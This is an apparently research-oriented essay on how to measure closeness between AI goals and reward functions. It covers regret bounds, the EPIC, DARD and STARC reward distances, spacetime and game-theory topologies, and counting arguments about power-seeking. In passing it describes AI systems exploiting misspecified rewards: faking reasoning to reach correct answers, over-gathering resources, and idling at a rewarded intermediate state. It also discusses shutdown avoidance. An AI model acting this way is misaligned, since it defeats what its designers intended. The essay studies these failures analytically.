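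*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes how the optimal policy depends on the reward when rewards are discounted by a factor g. Changing the rewards by at most e changes the value of each action, assuming optimal behavior afterward, by at most e/(1 − g). If each state has a unique best action under the given reward and all nearby rewards, the optimal policy also varies continuously. But if several actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the unique best. An agent that chose uniformly among m tied actions then switches to that one, which moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to it.

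Such jumps are harmless if the intended goal, which rates the tied options equally, includes everything the designers care about. Xu's main application is to cases where it doesn't. If a reward depends only on whether a language model's final answer is correct, honest reasoning and a shortcut with a made-up justification can tie, and a tiny bonus decides between them. Taking the shortcut then causes negligible regret as measured by the written reward, although the designers would mind a great deal. Similarly, someone who writes down "at least ten units" probably does not want the AI to gather a million.

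Xu proves that entropy regularization, which adds a reward for randomness, makes the policy continuous again but reduces its performance. How sharply the policy responds to small changes in utility depends on how much randomness remains. Suppose an agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility and a larger β means less randomness. Raising the utility of one of two tied options by 0.001 then moves its probability from 50% to about 52.5% when β = 100, but to more than 99.99% when β = 10,000.

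### Worst-case and expected regret

Each regret so far depends on a particular menu, the set of outcomes the agent can choose from. Measuring how close two goals are by regret requires combining regrets across menus somehow, and the earlier differences between topologies reappear at this step.

The first measure is the worst-case regret over all menus, with ties broken in the most damaging way. Suppose u has a best outcome, rung n, that beats every other rung by at least δ. If a goal v ranked another rung m at least as high as n, an AI with goal v could choose m from the menu containing only m and n, and lose at least δ by u's measure. So any goal close enough to u that its worst-case regret is below δ ranks n above every other rung, and is therefore not insatiable.

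Suppose that each menu is finite and drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. The chance that a menu includes a rung above N goes to 0 as N grows. For any goal u and tolerance t, choose N of at least 2 so that this chance is below t. Let v(n) be u(n)/2 up to rung N and 1 − 1/n above it, which makes v insatiable. If a menu has no rung above N, u and v rank its options identically, so they lead to the same choice when ties are broken by the same rule. On all other menus, the loss is at most 1. The expected regret is therefore below t, whichever of the two goals the designers intended.

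These are statements about stability. According to the first, certain goals stay satiable under small changes, and according to the second, no goal does. Neither shows that a set of goals is meager or residual, which would require a topology and a check that the space is a Baire space.

The distribution of menus has the same role here as the weights did earlier. Suppose an agent can reach rungs 1 to K, and the chance that K is at least n is 0.9^(n−1). Let the intended goal be "exactly ten units", and build v as above with N = 100. The agent's regret is 1 if it can reach rung 101 and 0 otherwise, so the expected regret is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. For a more capable agent, with 0.999 in place of 0.9, the same two goals give an expected regret of about 0.9. The worst-case regret is 1 for both agents.

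Infinite menus can restore stability. If an AI with an insatiable goal can choose from the whole ladder 1% of the time, it will pass over rung 10 on those occasions, and its expected regret will be at least 0.01. Weights that stayed above a fixed positive level had the same effect.

Worst-case regret over menus of certain outcomes also violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a true distance. Two steps that each produce little or no regret can lead from one goal to a very different one. Suppose u gives two outcomes utilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Changing these to 0.51 and 0.50, without changing the ranking of any outcomes, produces no regret. Swapping the two new values then produces a regret of 0.01. But an AI with the final goal can lose 0.8 as measured by u.

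Adding gambles to the menus removes the defect, up to a constant factor. Rescale every goal so that its infimum is 0 and its supremum is 1. If D is the uniform distance between u and v, and R is the worst-case regret over all menus of gambles, then

D/2 ≤ R ≤ 2D.

The right-hand inequality is the bound already proved. For the left-hand one, let a be an outcome with v(a) close to 1 and at least as large as v(a′) for some outcome a′ with u(a′) close to 1. Similarly, let b be an outcome with v(b) close to 0 and no larger than v(b′) for some outcome b′ with u(b′) close to 0. An AI with goal v never loses more than R, measured by u, so u(a) is at least about 1 − R and u(b) is at most about R. For any outcome x, some gamble that gives a with probability about v(x) and b otherwise has the same value as x under v. The AI might choose either, so their values under u differ by at most R. The gamble's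 value under u is also within about R of v(x), so u(x) and v(x) differ by at most about 2R. The approximations can be made as close as one likes, so the difference is at most 2R.

For rescaled goals, then, guarding against every possible menu of gambles amounts to adopting the uniform topology, in which insatiable goals are nowhere dense. Someone who thinks regret is the right standard still has to decide which menus to guard against, and I don't see how the idea of regret alone could settle that.

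### Distances between reward functions

Three published distances are designed to predict regret directly from reward functions, without training an agent. Each ignores some changes that don't affect which policies are best, much as earlier distances ignored the rescaling of utilities. An important example for rewards is potential shaping, which adds gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over an infinite run these additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect.

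| Distance | Changes it ignores | What its authors or successors prove about regret | Correlation with regret in tests by Skalse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (2020) | Potential shaping, positive scaling | Upper bound for optimal policies, given enough coverage | 0.778 |
| DARD (2022) | Potential shaping, positive scaling | No bound | 0.782 |
| STARC (2023) | The same, plus redistribution among next states | Upper and lower bounds for all policies in a finite environment | 0.856 |

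EPIC, the distance of Gleave and colleagues, first converts each reward function R to a standard form,

R(s, a, s′) + E[gR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − gR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The averages cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

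In a finite environment, the regret from optimizing the wrong reward is at most the product of 16K/(1 − g), the size of the true reward and the EPIC distance. K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy visits any transition more often than the coverage distribution does. If coverage is uniform, K is at most the number of triples of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 40,000 triples, and if K were that large, 16K/(1 − g) would be 64 million at g = 0.99. So the theorem guarantees that the regret vanishes as the distance does, but the bound is too large to be of much use at the distances one is likely to measure.

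Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards in several ways, trained agents on the learned rewards, and scored the agents by the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Reward function | Distance, random-policy coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training |
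|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the learned rewards, small distances went with good returns, even when the experimenters moved the wall. They designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, which it rates above the goal. Random exploration seldom reaches the spot and an expert almost never does, so under either kind of coverage Mirage looks like the best approximation in the table, but an agent trained on it does very badly. The problem is the same as in the million-outcome example, and only the mixed coverage reveals it.

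Very broad coverage also causes problems. EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, where a learned reward can take arbitrary values. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) proposed DARD, which uses a model of the environment to average over possible or nearly possible transitions. They prove that DARD is unaffected by potential shaping but give no regret bound.

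In one test, a reward matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and was random noise elsewhere. Its distance from the true reward was zero under DARD and up to 0.64 under EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward learned from labels led to a return of 82, and one learned from preferences led to a return of only 33. With coverage from random actions, the reward learned from labels was closer to the true reward under DARD (0.050 against 0.064) but farther from it under EPIC (0.182 against 0.165). DARD does poorly where neighboring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison.

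A distance in the STARC family does not change under three kinds of change to a reward function: shaping, scaling, and any redistribution of reward among the possible next states that leaves the expected reward for each action unchanged. Two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only in these ways, so their STARC distance is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

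Skalse and colleagues compare regret with the range of the true reward, which is the return of the best policy minus that of the worst. They prove that if a second reward prefers one policy to another, switching to the preferred policy lowers the true return by at most a constant times this range times the distance between the two rewards. They also prove that for some pair of policies, the drop is at least a smaller constant times the same product. Any two distances with both properties are within constant factors of each other, so they have the same topology. EPIC lacks the first property because its bound uses the overall size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies have similar returns. It lacks the second because two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance.

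This answer is nearly complete for a finite environment, but the constants depend on the environment, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions. A STARC distance also takes the worst case over policies in one environment rather than over all menus. If no policy can spend more than a share 0.9^n of its time at rung n, even a complete error about a high rung hardly changes any policy's average reward. As the ladder gets longer, worst-case regret in such an environment would therefore discount high rungs, as a weighted distance does.

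The constants matter in practice too. All norms are equivalent in finite dimensions, so replacing one with another leaves the topology unchanged, but it can greatly change how well a distance predicts regret. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation with regret from 0.856 to 0.873, while replacing the Euclidean norms in EPIC with versions of the maximum norm lowered its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

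Later work has mostly dealt with measuring the distance between reward functions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that an agent moving one square at a time on a 10-by-10 grid can make fewer than 400 transitions, although a reward function is formally defined on tens of thousands. They adapt EPIC to such sparse samples and report that their version is better at recognizing when rewards were inferred from the same agent's behavior. They avoid STARC's best-performing versions because those require estimating how well a policy does from each state, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy.

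*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. It compares rewards from repeated rounds of automated redesign with each benchmark's reference reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of robotics tasks and +0.08 on another. A useful distance would have given a clearly negative correlation. The coverage came from policies that were already competent, and similarly narrow coverage failed to detect Mirage. I also expect some rewards far from the reference to train good agents, because EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it counts against using EPIC as a routine check on a reward function.

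### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a three-state environment in which a seemingly slight error loses the agent all the reward it could have had. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability p at each step and arrives at an instrumental state with reward −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or move on to a terminal state, which gives a large reward M and then sends it back to the common state. The true objective is the average reward per step.

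Let M = 1,000 and p = 0.01. Always moving on earns 0.01 × 999/1.02, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a small reward for progress, M/20 = 50. Under the proxy, always moving on earns about 10.3 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 50. An agent that optimizes the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the true reward, which is the lowest average any policy can get.

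A much smaller bonus has the same effect, as long as the proxy reward for the instrumental state is above Mp/(1 + p). That threshold is about 1% of M here, and about 0.1% if p is 0.001. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for proxies that mix the true reward with each state's value, meaning how good the state is for earning future reward. If the share of value in the mixture stays above some fixed level, however small, optimizing the proxy gives the worst possible result once M is large enough and p is small enough.

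This doesn't contradict the 2e bound, which for average rewards applies without the factor 1/(1 − g). The proxy is wrong by 51 in the instrumental state, so the bound allows a loss of up to 102 per step, and the actual loss is about 10.8. The error is small only compared with M, which the agent can rarely collect. It is nearly five times the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also about 10.8. Skalse and colleagues divide by this gap for the same reason.

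Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can visit high-reward states only rarely, and it can often visit states that lead toward them but give much less reward than average. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also point to a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

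## How physics and game theory chose a topology

Regret defines closeness only after someone has decided which menus to guard against. Relativists and game theorists faced a similar decision when they needed to define closeness for spacetimes and for players' beliefs. In both fields, the most obvious topologies gave some answers that researchers thought were wrong, and researchers used those answers to guide their search for better topologies.

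### Stable properties of spacetime

General relativity describes a spacetime by its metric, which determines what clocks and rulers would measure at every event and which paths light can take. "Metric" here does not mean a distance between functions. Nobody can measure the metric with perfect accuracy, so nobody could confirm a property that an arbitrarily small change in it would destroy. As Fletcher (2014) recounts in *Similarity, Topology, and Physical Significance in Relativity Theory*, Stephen Hawking and others proposed that a property of a spacetime can be physically significant only if it is stable, meaning that all sufficiently close spacetimes share it.

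Relativists have mostly used two families of topologies to define "sufficiently close." In the compact-open topologies, a neighborhood of a spacetime restricts the metric, to within some tolerance, only on a bounded region. This corresponds to pointwise closeness on the ladder. In the open topologies, a neighborhood restricts the metric at every event, and the tolerance can shrink as fast as one likes as events go off to infinity. Their closest counterpart on the ladder is the box topology. Both families include versions that also compare derivatives of the metric. If the spacetime is compact, the two families coincide, much as the topologies that come from norms coincide on a finite ladder.

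The choice of topology affects whether time travel is typical. A closed timelike curve is the path of a traveler who always moves slower than light yet returns to an event in their own past. Fletcher proved that spacetimes with such curves are generic in the compact-open topologies, for much the same reason as with insatiable goals. A neighborhood in these topologies restricts the metric only on a bounded region. In any spacetime of infinite extent, one can alter the metric outside that region to create a closed timelike curve and stay within the neighborhood, so spacetimes with these curves are dense. They also form an open set, because the curve occupies only a bounded region, and a small enough change to the metric there leaves the traveler slower than light.

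Under the open topologies, by contrast, the absence of time travel can be stable. Flat spacetime, which has no gravity, is an example. Suppose a traveler's time coordinate changes at rate a and their position at rate b. In flat spacetime, with the speed of light set to 1, the traveler is slower than light when a² − b² > 0. If the metric changes by at most 0.1 at every event, the left-hand side changes by at most 0.1(a² + b²), so every traveler in the new spacetime satisfies

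1.1a² > 0.9b².

Travelers can now go up to about 11% faster than the original speed of light, but a is still never zero, so their time coordinate keeps changing in the same direction and they can't return to an earlier event. Therefore, no spacetime in this neighborhood has closed timelike curves.

Under Hawking's criterion, the absence of time travel is never physically significant if we use a compact-open topology, because every neighborhood of every infinite spacetime contains spacetimes that permit time travel. With an open topology, the absence of time travel can be significant in some spacetimes, including flat spacetime.

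### Geroch's three examples

Robert Geroch had argued in the early 1970s that the open topologies have the opposite fault, so the time-travel result may not settle the matter in their favor. Fletcher (2020), in *Global Spacetime Similarity*, sets out Geroch's three examples. Two of them change flat spacetime, whose metric is dt² − dx² − dy² − dz², by replacing the coefficient of dt².

In the first example, the new coefficient is

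1 + m/(1 + (x − m)²)

for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The added bump is centered at x = m and has height m. When m is 1,000, the coefficient is 1,001 at the center of the bump but only about 1.001 at x = 0. On any bounded region the bump eventually becomes negligible, so this sequence converges to flat spacetime in the compact-open topologies. Geroch found this unacceptable, because the bump gets larger as it moves away.

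In the second example, the coefficient is

1 + 1/(m² + x² + y² + z²).

The sequence doesn't converge to flat spacetime in the open topologies, though it ought to, since the bump stays centered at the origin of space and never rises above 1/m². A sequence converges in these topologies only if its members eventually equal the limit exactly outside some bounded region, and these bumps extend to every distance. A neighborhood whose tolerance shrinks fast enough toward infinity excludes all of them.

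The third example multiplies the whole metric by a positive number λ. This amounts to changing the unit of length, and Fletcher notes that the rescaled metrics can all represent the same physical spacetimes. But in the open topologies, if the spacetime is infinite, the rescaled metric does not vary continuously at any value of λ.

Hawking had objected to a different topology, which counts two spacetimes as close only if they coincide outside a bounded region. He argued that no measurement could be exact enough to confirm this. Fletcher points out that the objection applies equally to the open topologies, since their convergent sequences have to meet the same requirement.

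### One right topology, or one for each question

A topology with more open sets makes it easier for a property to be stable and harder for a sequence to converge. Adding or removing open sets to fix one of Geroch's complaints therefore tends to aggravate the other. Fletcher's 2014 paper develops this tension into a no-go result that affects every possible choice to some extent and the main candidates most severely. Fletcher recommends letting the details of each type of problem guide the choice, and giving up the hope some physicists had of finding a canonical topology that would be right for every inquiry.

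David Lerner, who studied the space of spacetime metrics in the early 1970s, favored the open topologies for questions about whole spacetimes. In a passage from his 1972 dissertation, quoted in Fletcher's lecture slides, Lerner asks whether nearly all physically reasonable, spatially closed cosmologies contain singularities, and whether the singularities survive small perturbations. He thinks that making these questions precise clearly requires a topology on the set of spacetimes.

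There is a good case for choosing an open topology. A singularity or a closed timelike curve can occur anywhere in a spacetime, and a topology that compares spacetimes only within a bounded region is poorly suited to detecting either. The open topologies are also very useful for proving that a property is unstable, because the proof carries over to every coarser topology. If every neighborhood of a spacetime in an open topology contains a spacetime without the property, then so does every neighborhood in a topology with fewer open sets.

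Curiel (2015), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, rejects Lerner's choice of topology for global questions and also doubts that any topology could answer Lerner's first question, about "nearly all" spacetimes, because the size of a set calls for a measure. Cosmologists often treat a topologically large set of spacetimes as a probable one, assuming that some suitable measure would agree with the topology. Curiel cites a theorem that the infinite-dimensional spaces in question have no nontrivial measure that agrees with a reasonable topology in the required way. The objection does not apply to Lerner's second question, about small perturbations, because that question concerns similarity, which calls for a topology.

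A drawback of Fletcher's proposal is that someone who wants a property to count as generic can look for a topology that makes it so. The obvious safeguard is to set the requirements for a topology before choosing one. In a 2020 paper, Fletcher complains that researchers usually introduce a topology without showing that it captures the kind of similarity they care about, and then tries to show this for one kind, the similarity of whole spacetimes.

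### A topology for whole spacetimes

On Fletcher's reading, Geroch's examples call for a topology that compares metrics everywhere and makes adding metrics and multiplying them by numbers continuous. No topology can fully satisfy both requirements. If addition and multiplication are continuous, then a change that is small when added to one metric must be small when added to any other. But Geroch's second bump is a small change to flat spacetime and a huge change to a spacetime in which the coefficient of dt² is e^t instead of 1, because e^t approaches 0 in the distant past. With m = 1,000, the bump is at most one millionth, but at t = −20 and the origin of space it is about 485 times the coefficient it is added to.

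Fletcher constructs the global topology, which gives up part of the second requirement. Comparing two metrics at an event requires an auxiliary yardstick that turns their difference into a number. The open topologies allow every yardstick, including those that magnify differences without limit toward infinity. In the global topology, a neighborhood of a metric g uses only yardsticks by which g itself stays within fixed limits, so changes are measured in proportion to g. Addition is then continuous among metrics that behave similarly toward infinity, but not in general.

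On infinite spacetimes, the global topology has more open sets than the corresponding compact-open topology and fewer than the open one, and it gives the answer Geroch wanted in all three examples. Physically, a sequence converges in the global topology if all observers whose instruments have bounded precision agree that their measurements converge. In the open topologies, the observers' precision may increase without limit toward infinity.

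Fletcher also proves a result that partly vindicates Lerner. If a property depends only on the paths of light and not on lengths or durations, as the existence of closed timelike curves does, then it is stable in the global topology exactly when it is stable in the open one, and dense in one exactly when it is dense in the other. This extends a theorem of Hawking's to the global topology. Hawking showed that a spacetime has a time function, which assigns each event a number that increases along every traveler's path, exactly when it has no causal loops and small changes do not create any, with "small" defined by the open topology. Fletcher's result does not cover singularities, which Lerner asked about, and Fletcher suspects that results about them sometimes depend on which of the two topologies is used. Fletcher does not show that the global topology is the only one that meets Geroch's demands.

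### The electronic mail game

In game theory, the objects to compare are states of belief. What a player should do can depend on what they believe about the payoffs, what they believe the other player believes about the payoffs, and so on. Game theorists call this infinite list of beliefs a type. The first entry is the first-order belief, and the second is the second-order belief. These levels have the same role as the rungs of the ladder.

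In the product topology, types converge when their beliefs converge at each level separately. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that two types' beliefs can agree up to any given finite level and still lead to different behavior. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* gives a version of this example with convenient numbers.

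Two players each decide whether to attack. Staying out earns 0. Attacking together earns each player θ, and attacking alone earns θ − 1. The number θ is either 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2, whose computer confirms it. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player then knows how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

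If it were common knowledge that θ is 0.4, attacking would be reasonable for a player who expects the other to attack, and staying out would be reasonable for one who expects the other to stay out. With the messages, nobody should ever attack:

- If θ is −0.4, player 1 knows it and stays out, because attacking loses money whatever player 2 does.
- If player 2 receives nothing, there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4 and player 1 is staying out. Attacking would earn at most (2/3)(−1.4) + (1/3)(0.4) = −0.8, so player 2 stays out.
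- If player 1 sends a message and hears nothing back, the message may have been lost, or the confirmation may have been. The first is twice as likely, so there is a 2/3 chance that player 2 received nothing and is staying out. Attacking would earn at most (2/3)(−0.6) + (1/3)(0.4), or about −0.27.
- The last calculation repeats at every later stage. However many messages have arrived, a player who is waiting for a reply thinks it twice as likely that their own last message was lost.

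A player who has sent and received a hundred messages in total knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other player knows it, and so on for a hundred levels. As the number of messages grows, the types converge in the product topology to the type for which θ = 0.4 is common knowledge. But attacking never becomes reasonable, and its expected loss never falls below about 0.27.

If the alternative value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, player 1 attacks whenever θ is 1.2, and the same chain of reasoning leads every type to attack. Two players can therefore have the same beliefs up to the hundredth level even though one should certainly attack and the other should certainly stay out.

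### Generic uniqueness, and where it fails

An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination of actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the actions that remain. When θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, both actions are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz prove a result that generalizes the electronic mail game. They assume that each action would be strictly best under some possible payoffs, whatever the other players did. Then, for any type from a finite model and any action that is rationalizable for it, there are types arbitrarily close in the product topology for which that action is the only rationalizable one.

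Yildiz concludes that the types with a unique rationalizable action form an open and dense set. The set is open because a small enough change in beliefs cannot make a new action rationalizable, and it is dense because perturbations like those in the electronic mail game are always available. By this standard, types with several rationalizable actions are exceptional, although they are common in game theorists' models.

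This conclusion depends on the topology. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, define closeness by behavior instead of by beliefs. Given a type t, a game and an action, let h(t) be the smallest ε for which the action is rationalizable when players accept any action that falls short of the best reply by at most ε. In the strategic topology, the distance between types t and t′ is

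Σ β^m sup |h(t) − h(t′)|,

where the sum runs over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and β is a number between 0 and 1. For each m, the supremum covers all actions in all games that have m actions per player and payoffs within a fixed bound. Dekel and colleagues show that no topology that comes from a distance can have fewer open sets and still make h continuous for every game and action.

The electronic mail types do not converge to common knowledge in this topology, since h for attacking stays at 0.27 or more along the sequence but is 0 or less under common knowledge. Generic uniqueness also fails. When θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, attacking is better by 0.4 if the other player attacks, and staying out is better by 0.6 if the other stays out. Because these margins are positive, both actions remain rationalizable for every type close enough to this one in the strategic topology. The types with a unique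 rationalizable action still form an open set, but this set is no longer dense, so neither uniqueness nor its absence is typical.

Weinstein and Yildiz use the product topology anyway because it suits a researcher who can observe only finitely many levels of the players' beliefs, with limited accuracy. If the true type belongs to a set that is open in this topology, sufficiently precise observations would show that it does. If a set is dense, no observation could rule out that it contains the true type. The product topology describes what a researcher could learn about the players, while the strategic topology describes when players would act alike. A set of types can therefore be generic in one but not in the other.

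*Uniform topologies on types* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2010) reports a result by Ely and Pęski about the types at which behavior is continuous, in a certain sense, in every game. These types are residual in the product topology, but they include no type from a finite model. Almost all the types used in applied work belong to the complement of this set, which is negligible in the product topology.

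### Whether finite models are enough

Economists usually work with models that have only finitely many types. Whether this loses anything depends on how well the types in these models, called finite types, can approximate the others. Dekel and colleagues prove that finite types are dense in the strategic topology, so for any type and any game, some finite type behaves almost identically. They also show that finite types are meager in that topology, but finite types can still serve as approximations because that requires only density.

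The factor β^m in the strategic distance gives less weight to games with many actions, much as the weights on the ladder discounted high rungs. Without it, the distance is the largest difference in h over all games, which gives the uniform strategic topology. Chen and colleagues prove that finite types are nowhere dense in this topology. They first show that the types in a version of the electronic mail game stay at least a fixed distance from every finite type. They then mix a small amount of the electronic mail beliefs into any finite type. The result is close to the original type, but no sequence of finite types converges to it. A finite model can therefore approximate a type well in any one game, but in general no single finite model does so in every game. This matters to economists who design auctions or voting rules, because they choose the game after modeling the beliefs.

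| Set of types | Product topology | Strategic topology | Uniform strategic topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique rationalizable action in a given game | open and dense | open, not dense | open, not dense |
| Finite types | dense and meager | dense and meager | nowhere dense |

Economists also often assume a common prior, which means that the players' beliefs all come from one shared probability distribution and differ only because of private information. *Properties of the Product Topology on the Universal Type Space* (Oyama, 2015) describes a result by Lipman under which two players can openly disagree about the odds and yet match a pair with a common prior through any finite number of levels. Dekel and colleagues use a simple trade to show that such approximations do not preserve behavior. If both players agree to trade, one gains 1 and the other loses 2, and which of two states is true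 determines who gains. Players who each put a 90% chance on the state that favors them expect to gain 0.7 from trading. With a common prior, they cannot both expect to gain, because their payoffs add up to −1. Dekel and colleagues show that agreeing to trade is then not even within 1/4 of being rationalizable.

The choice of topology also depends on whether payoffs are bounded. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large, then for any two types there is some game in which they behave very differently. The only topology that makes behavior continuous is then the discrete one, in which every set is open and no type can approximate another. Dekel and colleagues and Chen and colleagues agree that behavior is the standard, but that standard doesn't determine which games to include or how to combine them. Dekel and colleagues regard uniformity over all games as too demanding to be of much interest, whereas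 Chen and colleagues find the two strategic topologies equally compelling at the outset.

### From single types to whole models

Weinstein and Yildiz compare the beliefs players hold when they act. Other economists compare whole models, including the prior probability of each type. By that measure, the electronic mail game is far from common knowledge that θ = 0.4, because θ has only a 50% chance of taking that value in the game. Weinstein and Yildiz report that when Kajii and Morris also required the prior probabilities to be close, players still stayed out in some nearby model but did not attack in any.

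In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) work with whole models of this kind. An information structure is a probability distribution over the payoff state and the players' types. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. It is approximate common knowledge if it is common p-belief for some p close to 1. Two information structures are close if, with high probability under each, it is approximate common knowledge that the players' beliefs are close to beliefs that occur in both.

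The messages in the electronic mail game never produce approximate common knowledge that θ is 0.4. A player 2 who has received no messages assigns that value a probability of only 1/3, and each later type assigns a probability of only 1/3 to the other player being further along in the exchange. By induction, no type has common p-belief that θ is 0.4 for any p above 1/3, however many messages are exchanged.

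Bergemann and colleagues prove that their topology is the coarsest under which equilibrium outcomes vary continuously. Their notion of equilibrium lets players coordinate using signals that reveal nothing new about the payoffs or each other's beliefs. They also show that two information structures are close in this topology exactly when the players' types are, with high probability, close in the strategic topology of 2006. They then prove that simple structures are dense. A structure is simple if it has finitely many types and no two types of the same player share a first-order belief. Someone designing what players learn in order to influence how they act can therefore consider only simple structures.

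### What carries over to goals

Geroch's examples have direct counterparts on the ladder, which can serve as three tests of a topology on goals. The first is whether goals stay apart when their disagreement moves to ever higher rungs without shrinking. The second is whether goals converge when their disagreement shrinks to zero on all rungs at once. The third is whether multiplying a utility function by a number close to 1 counts as a small change.

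| Test | Pointwise | Uniform | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement that only moves up the ladder | fails | passes | passes |
| Disagreement that shrinks on all rungs at once | passes | passes | fails |
| Slight rescaling | passes | passes for bounded utilities | fails |

The uniform topology does best, and under it insatiable goals are nowhere dense. But it fails the third test for unbounded utilities such as u(n) = n, because u and 1.001u differ by more than any fixed amount on high enough rungs. A topology similar to Fletcher's global topology could fix this by measuring each difference in proportion to the utility itself.

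Weinstein and Yildiz's interpretation of the product topology also applies here. Suppose a developer checks how an AI values finitely many outcomes, each with limited accuracy. Insatiable and satiable goals are both dense in the pointwise topology, so no such check could rule out either kind. Insatiable goals are also residual, but that doesn't change what the developer can learn from the check. A claim that most goals are insatiable would therefore need support from something other than the pointwise topology.

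Like the regret measures, the strategic topologies derive closeness from what agents do. They suggest a procedure for goals, which is to decide what should vary continuously and then look for the topology with the fewest open sets that makes it do so. Relativists broadly agreed that they wanted to know which conclusions hold despite imperfect measurement, and game theorists that they wanted to predict strategic behavior. But people who worry about an AI with the wrong goal have no single question of this kind. They may want to know what tests could detect, how much harm an agent with certain options would do them, or whether any options at all would lead to disaster. The first question points toward the pointwise topology and the last toward the uniform one, while the right topology for the second depends on the options.

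Geroch's first test is also less compelling for goals than for spacetimes. Distant regions of a spacetime are part of it whether or not anyone goes there, so a large bump is a large difference wherever it is. But a goal assigns values to outcomes that mostly never happen, and changing the values of rungs that the agent can't reach doesn't change what the agent does.

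## From a generic property to a prediction about a trained AI

A theorem about generic goals does not by itself concern any particular AI. To turn one into a forecast, someone would have to argue along these lines:

1. Under some topology, a residual set of goals has a dangerous property.
2. That topology reflects the ways in which training can miss the intended goal.
3. A trained AI will therefore probably have the dangerous property.

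The familiar form of this argument counts goals instead. As *counting arguments in ai safety* describes it, the argument starts from a space containing many more Xs than Ys and concludes that an X is much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In the post's example, the goals compatible with human survival occupy "only a tiny corner" of the space of goals a superintelligent AI could have. The topological form would replace the tiny corner with a meager set.

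### What the finite theorems prove

Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting permutations favor each action. The count does not depend on how close reward functions are to one another. They note that it weights every permutation equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

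An example from David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* shows how much this differs from a claim about nearby goals. An agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms. Shutdown has a reward of 3, two states in the left-hand room have 2, two in the right-hand room have 1, and three states that the agent only passes through have 0. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward shuts itself down. If we shuffle the eight rewards in every possible way, shutdown is the only best choice in about 19% of cases. But if we change each reward by less than 1/2, shutdown is still best, because its reward stays above 2.5 and all the others stay below. Shuffling can swap the 3 with a 1, which is a large change by any measure that compares the rewards state by state.

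Thorstad objects that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. Permutations would matter if a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given the agent permuted values, but that is a claim about training that the theorem does not prove.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in shutdown or in any of nine other states, all with different rewards. Shutdown is best in one in ten permutations of the rewards. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states, it contains the best state in 91% of permutations, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this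 reply but points out that anyone who makes it has given up counting permutations.

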